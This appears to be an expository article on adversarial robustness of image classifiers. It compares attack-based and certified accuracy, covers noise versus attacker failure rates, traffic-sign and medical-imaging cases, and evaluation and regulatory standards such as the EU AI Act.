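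Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. That is about a billion times the compute of their largest run, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation. It also assumes the same training method and family of networks. The leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% with the same architecture as their record network, using a method that modifies a network after training, so scaling is not the only way to make progress.

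The limit of 90% may partly reflect the test. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered images that the record network got wrong, and averaged about 64% correct. Assuming they would have labelled all the other altered images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or a different one had appeared. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

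The study used perturbations of the customary size, 8/255, which is less than a third the size of the changes that earlier work had found to mislead people reliably. The choice of network to attack may explain the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that altered images fool people more easily if the attack targeted a robust network. But three researchers are a small sample, and they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so some of their errors come from the tiny, blurry photographs and not from the attack.

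Bartoldson and colleagues gave the same altered images to GPT-4, a general-purpose model released in 2023 that can label a picture from written instructions, and it labeled 44.12% of them correctly. The attack targeted a different network, so this figure is not GPT-4's robust accuracy. An attack designed for GPT-4 could lower its accuracy further.

Robust classifiers do not necessarily draw the boundaries between classes where people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet networks classified differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time on pictures made with it, but their average had to be 50% because exactly one network in each pair agrees with any given answer. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not involved in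 making the pictures. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Certified accuracy

The figures so far come from attacks. Networks with built-in Lipschitz limits provide certificates instead, but mostly for much smaller perturbations. Papers on these networks usually report results for ℓ2 perturbations of size 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

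These networks rely on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. A layer with such weights cannot enlarge a perturbation. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compute the weights $W$ of each layer from a smaller matrix $V$:

$$W = I - 2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}.$$

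This reverses the part of the input that lies along the columns of $V$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If $V$ is the single column (1, 0), for example, the layer turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), and both have length 5. The network, BRONet, also uses a training loss that gives less weight to images with large margins, because a network with a limited Lipschitz constant can't enlarge every margin at once.

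*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weights orthogonal during training instead of recomputing them from other parameters. It also replaces convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring parts of an image, with shifts of values between neighbouring positions. These changes made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

| Network | Test accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
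|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| BRONet, ImageNet with generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

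LipNeXt improves test accuracy more than certified accuracy. With generated images, it gains 5.5 points of test accuracy over BRONet on CIFAR-10 but only 1.3 points of certified accuracy at 108/255. It also has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than BRONet's, although BRONet used generated images.

Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for ℓ2 perturbations of size 1. It has a test accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. The previous best certified accuracy in their comparison was 14.2%. Its test accuracy is 16 points lower than that of the network they trained for perturbations of size 36/255.

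More data also helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite work by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy. They also caution that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its certificates depend on rounding errors throughout. Tobler and colleagues found faulty certificates, which is a reason to check this dependence.

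The certified results are not comparable with the 75.28% for ℓ∞ changes. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, a certificate for an ℓ2 size of 108/255 covers changes of up to about 2/255 in each, a quarter of the customary ℓ∞ size. On a 224 × 224 photograph, an ℓ2 size of 1 allows every value to change by about two thirds of a grey level.

### Other perturbation sizes and individual images

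As with the MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues, robust accuracy at one perturbation size only loosely bounds robust accuracy at other sizes. If a network has a test accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3% at 4/255, its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures at 2/255, and anywhere from zero to 62.3% at 8/255. The ranking of certified networks also changes with perturbation size. At 36/255, AOL, an older CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of only 71.6%, certifies 64.0% of images, while LipNeXt without generated images certifies 73.2%. At 108/255, AOL is ahead, with 49.0% to LipNeXt's 43.3%.

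Results at several sizes give a rough distribution of the certified radii. For LipNeXt with generated images on CIFAR-10, the test images divide as follows:

| Prediction and certified ℓ2 radius | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 7.3% |
| Correct, below 36/255 | 11.0% |
| Correct, 36/255 to 72/255 | 13.1% |
| Correct, 72/255 to 108/255 | 12.8% |
| Correct, at least 108/255 | 55.8% |

The critical radii themselves may be larger. A user also can't determine the radius for a new image from the shares, because each new image needs its own certificate.

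None of these accuracy figures limits the width of an individual image's output range, because robust accuracy depends only on whether the worst-case margin is positive. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a perturbation of ℓ2 size $\varepsilon$ can change each score by at most $\varepsilon$, so no output range can be wider than $2\varepsilon$, or about 0.85 when $\varepsilon$ is 108/255. This limit follows from the network's construction and holds regardless of its accuracy.

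## What the gap means for deployment

Whether a wide output range causes errors in use depends on who or what changes the images. An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Fog, glare and camera movement also change images, but not in ways chosen to fool the classifier. The image pipeline adds random sensor noise, then compresses and resizes each image in a fixed way. Developers can apply the same compression and resizing to their test images and measure the effect directly. An attacker's changes are harder to test because the most damaging change differs from image to image and has to be searched for.

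### One classifier with two failure counts

Consider a hypothetical classifier that labels a million images a day. For 250,000 of the images, some change within the perturbation set alters the prediction, while random noise from the same set alters 1,000 predictions a day. Both can be true because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up.

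Noise from this set can't change a stable prediction, so all 1,000 changes occur among the 250,000 unstable images. The prediction for each of those images has, on average, a 0.4% chance of changing. An operator who faces no attackers can plan for a 0.1% failure rate. An attacker succeeds one time in four on a randomly chosen image, and almost every time if they can pick the image.

If attackers alter a randomly chosen share $q$ of the images, they change $250{,}000\,q$ predictions a day, and noise changes $1{,}000\,(1 - q)$ predictions on the remaining images. These are equal when $q$ is about 0.4%, or 4,000 images a day. Below that share, noise changes more predictions than attackers do.

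### Whether small worst-case changes matter

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the best-known case against worrying about small worst-case changes. Nearly every defence paper they surveyed assumed that the attacker is given a random image and can make only a small change to it. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to accept this limit and found no convincing example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

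Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. This takes an average of 20 tries if the classifier misclassifies one image in 20, but eight if it misclassifies one in eight. Robust training on CIFAR-10 raises the error rate by roughly this much on average, so it can make this attack easier.

Protection against small changes also may not extend to larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST network that its developers had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, its accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a random line across a digit also caused an error, after a median of six tries.

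These are good reasons not to treat robust accuracy as a measure of security, but they don't make a wide output range harmless when there is an attacker. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, and robust accuracy can't rise when the perturbation set grows. Output ranges over small sets may therefore overstate the risk from ordinary noise and understate the risk from a real attacker.

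One member of the team, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of the argument. He wrote that the amount of input space a classifier gets wrong rarely matters for security. It matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other classifiers. He recommended choosing a classifier by estimating how often attackers will be present. Suppose classifier 1 has the higher test accuracy, $A_1 > A_2$, and classifier 2 has the higher robust accuracy, $R_2 > R_1$. Classifier 2 makes fewer errors overall if the share of attacked images is above

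$$\frac{A_1 - A_2}{(A_1 - A_2) + (R_2 - R_1)}.$$

For the invented data set with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, this share is 4.87 / (4.87 + 94.87), or about 4.9%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real networks in which the share was 7.1%. That comparison used a ten-step attack, which may have missed failures. If it missed more failures in the defended network, the true share is higher.

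### Failures under natural changes

Natural changes, even ones that are hard to see, can also cause many errors. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side, covering about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four experts compared the frames and removed any that looked noticeably different from the original. A classifier was then counted as correct on a video only if it classified every remaining frame correctly. This score is robust accuracy with a finite perturbation set made of real photographs.

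The median loss of accuracy across 45 classifiers was 16 points on one collection of videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 10 points on another, YTBB-Robust. These are some of the individual results:

| Network and collection | Original frame | Worst nearby frame | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 points |
| ResNet-152 trained on video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 points |
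| ResNet-50, YTBB-Robust | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 points |
| ResNeXt-101 trained against ℓ∞ changes, YTBB-Robust | 53.6% | 43.2% | 10.4 points |
| ResNet-152 trained on video frames, YTBB-Robust | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 points |

Training against ℓ∞ changes gave a modest benefit of about three points over networks of similar accuracy. Training on noisy images gave no substantial benefit. One likely reason is that natural changes often lie outside the usual perturbation sets. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes pixel values along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full range.

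The frames are natural, but picking the worst of about 20 is still a worst-case test. On YTBB-Robust, the ResNet-152 failed on a nearby frame for about 8.8% of the videos whose original frame it classified correctly. If errors on different frames were independent, an error rate of 0.46% per frame would produce this result. Errors on similar frames probably occur together, so the rate per frame is likely higher. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work by Gu and colleagues in which the best classifiers lost about 3% of accuracy on nearby frames, but people did not check that those frames looked alike.

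Test accuracy is a better guide to failures of this kind than to failures under attack. In Shankar and colleagues' results, accuracy on the worst frame rose roughly in line with accuracy on the original frame. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, also found that more accurate networks were more robust to changes between video frames. By contrast, the two CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier had almost the same test accuracy but very different accuracies under attack. Both video studies are from 2019, and today's more accurate networks may lose less accuracy between frames.

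### Traffic signs on the road

Whether a classifier's failures reach the driver depends on the rest of the vehicle's software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from popular brands by putting printed stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from the cars' recognition systems. Because they had no access to those systems, they used three published methods to design stickers that would fool two publicly available networks. They tested five combinations of car and sign, for a total of 30 tests.

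The signs stayed hidden in only two of the 30 tests, both with stop signs and the same car, and in those two the attack worked on all three runs. That is a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed for one network were tried on another. But each test had only three runs, and three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The team drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, so the results may differ at higher speeds or in worse light.

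These results do not show that the cars' networks have narrow output ranges, because the attackers could not search for weaknesses specific to each network, and large stickers lie outside the usual small perturbation sets.

Memory may also help explain the low success rate. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reported the sign. This kind of memory makes signs harder to hide, because an attacker has to prevent detection at every moment when the car could detect the sign. With a 90% chance at each of ten independent moments, the attacker succeeds only 35% of the time. Memory also makes false signs easier to plant, because one success is enough. Even a 10% chance at each of the ten moments gives 65% overall. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published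 hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

A stable classifier also can't help if an earlier stage misses the sign. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that runs on vehicle hardware and has separate stages for finding a sign and classifying it. On dark rural roads, the weak point was finding the sign, and the classifier was usually right once a sign had been found. The classifier also labelled signs that belonged to none of its 41 classes, including one as "direction" with 50% confidence, and such labels would be wrong even if they were proven stable.

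Signs also differ between countries, and no set of small perturbations covers those differences. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, point out that networks trained on one region's signs often do much worse elsewhere. They built a dataset of more than a million sign images in 454 categories, with separate tests for unfamiliar regions, rare signs and unclear images.

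### Medical images

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* found that equipment settings differ between breast screening clinics in ways likely to affect how images look, and that machines from one manufacturer were running different software versions. Developers probably trained their AI systems on older images from other machines, so the audit recommends independent tests of how the systems respond to such differences.

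*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports on images from a real screening programme. Some of the variation may not be due to the AI, because cancer detection rates also differed between devices when radiologists worked without it. The number of cancers was small too. A difference between devices is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove that the classifier is sensitive to the device.

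Attacks on medical classifiers can be very effective in the laboratory. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites results in which changes of size 0.004 reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about one grey level out of 255. The review does not report whether any of these classifiers was in clinical use. The results show that such classifiers can be fragile, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how often an attack will happen.

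### Robustness as a probability

When no attacker is choosing the changes to an image, the probability of failure is more useful to know than the worst case. A classifier is probabilistically robust if the probability that a random change alters its prediction is below a stated limit, such as one in a million, or equal to it. This probability depends on the distribution of the changes, so a result for Gaussian noise does not apply to blur or glare.

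Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how a network's average error grows with noise. They add Gaussian noise to each numeric input, in proportion to how much that input varies across the data. For classifiers, the error is a Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer and runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one. Let $E_\sigma$ be the average error over the test set with noise of relative size $\sigma$. Their measure is the smallest limit that the average error stays within in at least 95% of noise samples:

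$$\rho(\sigma) = \min\{\theta : P(E_\sigma \le \theta) \ge 0.95\}.$$

They estimate this limit by running the network on many noisy copies of the data. They then divide the estimate by the error without noise and plot the result against $\sigma$ to get a robustness curve. The curve is nearly flat at first, then rises quickly and levels off as noise obscures the image.

One of their networks classified 97.9% of 1,000 MNIST digits correctly and had an average error of 0.0137 without noise. The noise level at which the limit reached twice that error depended on how many pixels were noisy:

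| Chance that a pixel gets noise | σ at which the limit doubles |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.465 |
| 50% | 0.282 |
| 75% | 0.203 |
| 100% | 0.153 |

A developer can use such a curve to decide how much sensor noise to accept. Comparing curves from different tasks is less useful, because dividing by the original error makes accurate networks look fragile. Even at twice its original error, the digit network had about a quarter of the error that a heart disease network had without noise.

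Robustness curves can also hide rare failures. If the prediction for one of 1,000 digits goes from perfect to completely wrong, the average error rises by 0.001, which moves the curve only from 1 to 1.07. In the invented example, the 1,000 daily failures from noise would also raise the average error by at most 0.001. The curve would not show the 250,000 images that an attacker could exploit, and the 95% limit leaves out the worst one in 20 noise samples.

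An average also doesn't show which images fail. The 1,000 daily failures could come from 1,000 images whose predicted labels nearly always change under noise, or from 250,000 whose labels change 0.4% of the time. To distinguish these cases, developers have to test images separately, and measuring low failure rates takes many runs. If a classifier makes no errors on $n$ noisy copies of an image, its failure rate for that image is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs per image.

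### Using the range to accept or refer an image

For a system that acts on a score, checking whether the output range crosses the operating threshold, the score at which the system's decision changes, is most useful. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* examined Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial system that scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100. Its developer recommends recalling patients for further tests at scores of 10 or more. The evaluation also tried other thresholds, including 4.5.

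With these invented output ranges, the decision would be:

| Output range | Threshold 4.5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | Unstable | No recall |
| 8 to 12 | Recall | Unstable |
| 40 to 70 | Recall | Recall |

Only the widest range gives a stable decision at both thresholds. The table assumes exact ranges. With only outer and inner bounds, some cases may remain undecided.

*Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system* gives an example of variation that doesn't affect the decision. A robot, experts and non-experts repeatedly scanned the same benign lesion, and an AI model classified every set of images correctly. The model's probability of cancer still varied from scan to scan. For the robot's scans, the standard deviation was 29% of the average, but the average was only about 1%. Variation like this would change the decision only if the threshold were also very low. Repeated scans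 are only a sample, so they don't show the full range of outputs.

When a system can't show that a decision is stable, it can abstain and refer the image to a person. This reduces coverage, the share of images the system decides by itself. In the invented example, referring every unstable image would reduce coverage to 75%. Staff would have to check 250,000 images a day to prevent 1,000 failures from noise, or 250 images for each failure prevented. At ten seconds per image, that is almost 700 hours of work a day. This is probably too much work for an operator who faces only noise, but it may be worthwhile for one who expects attacks. An incomplete verifier would reduce coverage further, because it would fail to prove that some stable decisions are stable.

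Checking only the images with the smallest radii reduces coverage less. Liu and colleagues rejected 75% of the misclassified images and 3% of the correct ones for an MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy. If those shares hold for the whole test set, coverage is about 96%, and the error rate among accepted images falls from 1.38% to 0.36%. The same check also rejected between 95% and 100% of attacked images, depending on the attack.

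It worked less well on a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy, where images altered by one simple attack had almost the same radii as correctly classified images. Attackers could also adapt. Many attacks stop just past the decision boundary, which leaves a small radius, but going further can produce a larger one. On a small MNIST network, larger attack steps did produce larger radii.

Slow computation also limits the use of such checks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a complete verifier averaged 11 seconds per run on an MNIST network with only 100 units, and estimating a radius takes several runs. An incomplete verifier took less than a second per run. Networks with built-in Lipschitz limits avoid this delay. A moving car may have no time to refer an image to a person, so it needs some other safe response, such as slowing down or waiting for more frames.

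### What an evaluation should report

A robustness figure is hard to interpret unless the evaluation describes the perturbation set, including the distance measure, the size limit and the reason for choosing them. Gilmer and colleagues recommend basing that choice on a real system and describing what an attacker could do to it. An evaluation should also state whether the figure comes from random sampling, an attack or a proof, and whether the tested system uses the same image processing as the deployed one.

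Reporting both bounds shows how much the evaluation leaves open. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 images, with these invented results:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 60 |
| Correct, and an attack found a failure | 250 |
| Correct, and undecided | 80 |
| Correct, and proven stable | 610 |

The robust accuracy is between 61%, if all the undecided images are unstable, and 69%, if they are all stable. If the developer leaves out both the initial errors and the undecided images, the result is 610 / 860 = 70.9%, which is above the 69% maximum. A report should therefore keep all 1,000 images in the total and give the number in each group.

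Results for each class matter because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. With 20 equally common classes, robust accuracy can be 95% overall but 0% for one class. Some errors are also worse than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of a system that reads a 20 speed limit as 70, which could make a car speed up dangerously. Mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing is usually less serious, because both signs warn the driver. An evaluation should therefore report how often perturbations change the predicted class and which wrong classes they can produce.

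Readers can also check whether the results are consistent. An attacker who accepts any wrong class has an easier task than one who needs a particular wrong class, so accuracy should be lower against the first. Gilmer and colleagues call the opposite result "hardness inversion". It usually means the search for failures was incomplete.

### Legal and technical standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or specify a perturbation set. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* warns that people in different fields understand "robustness"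 differently and could therefore interpret the rules differently. A provider that states a test accuracy of 99.5% still needs separate evidence of robustness.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply directly to traffic-sign recognition in a car.

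ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on neural network robustness, covers the use of formal methods, such as solvers and interval calculations, to prove that a network has a stated property over a stated set of inputs. Assessors have to choose the property and the set themselves. The standard is voluntary, so it has no legal application date of its own.
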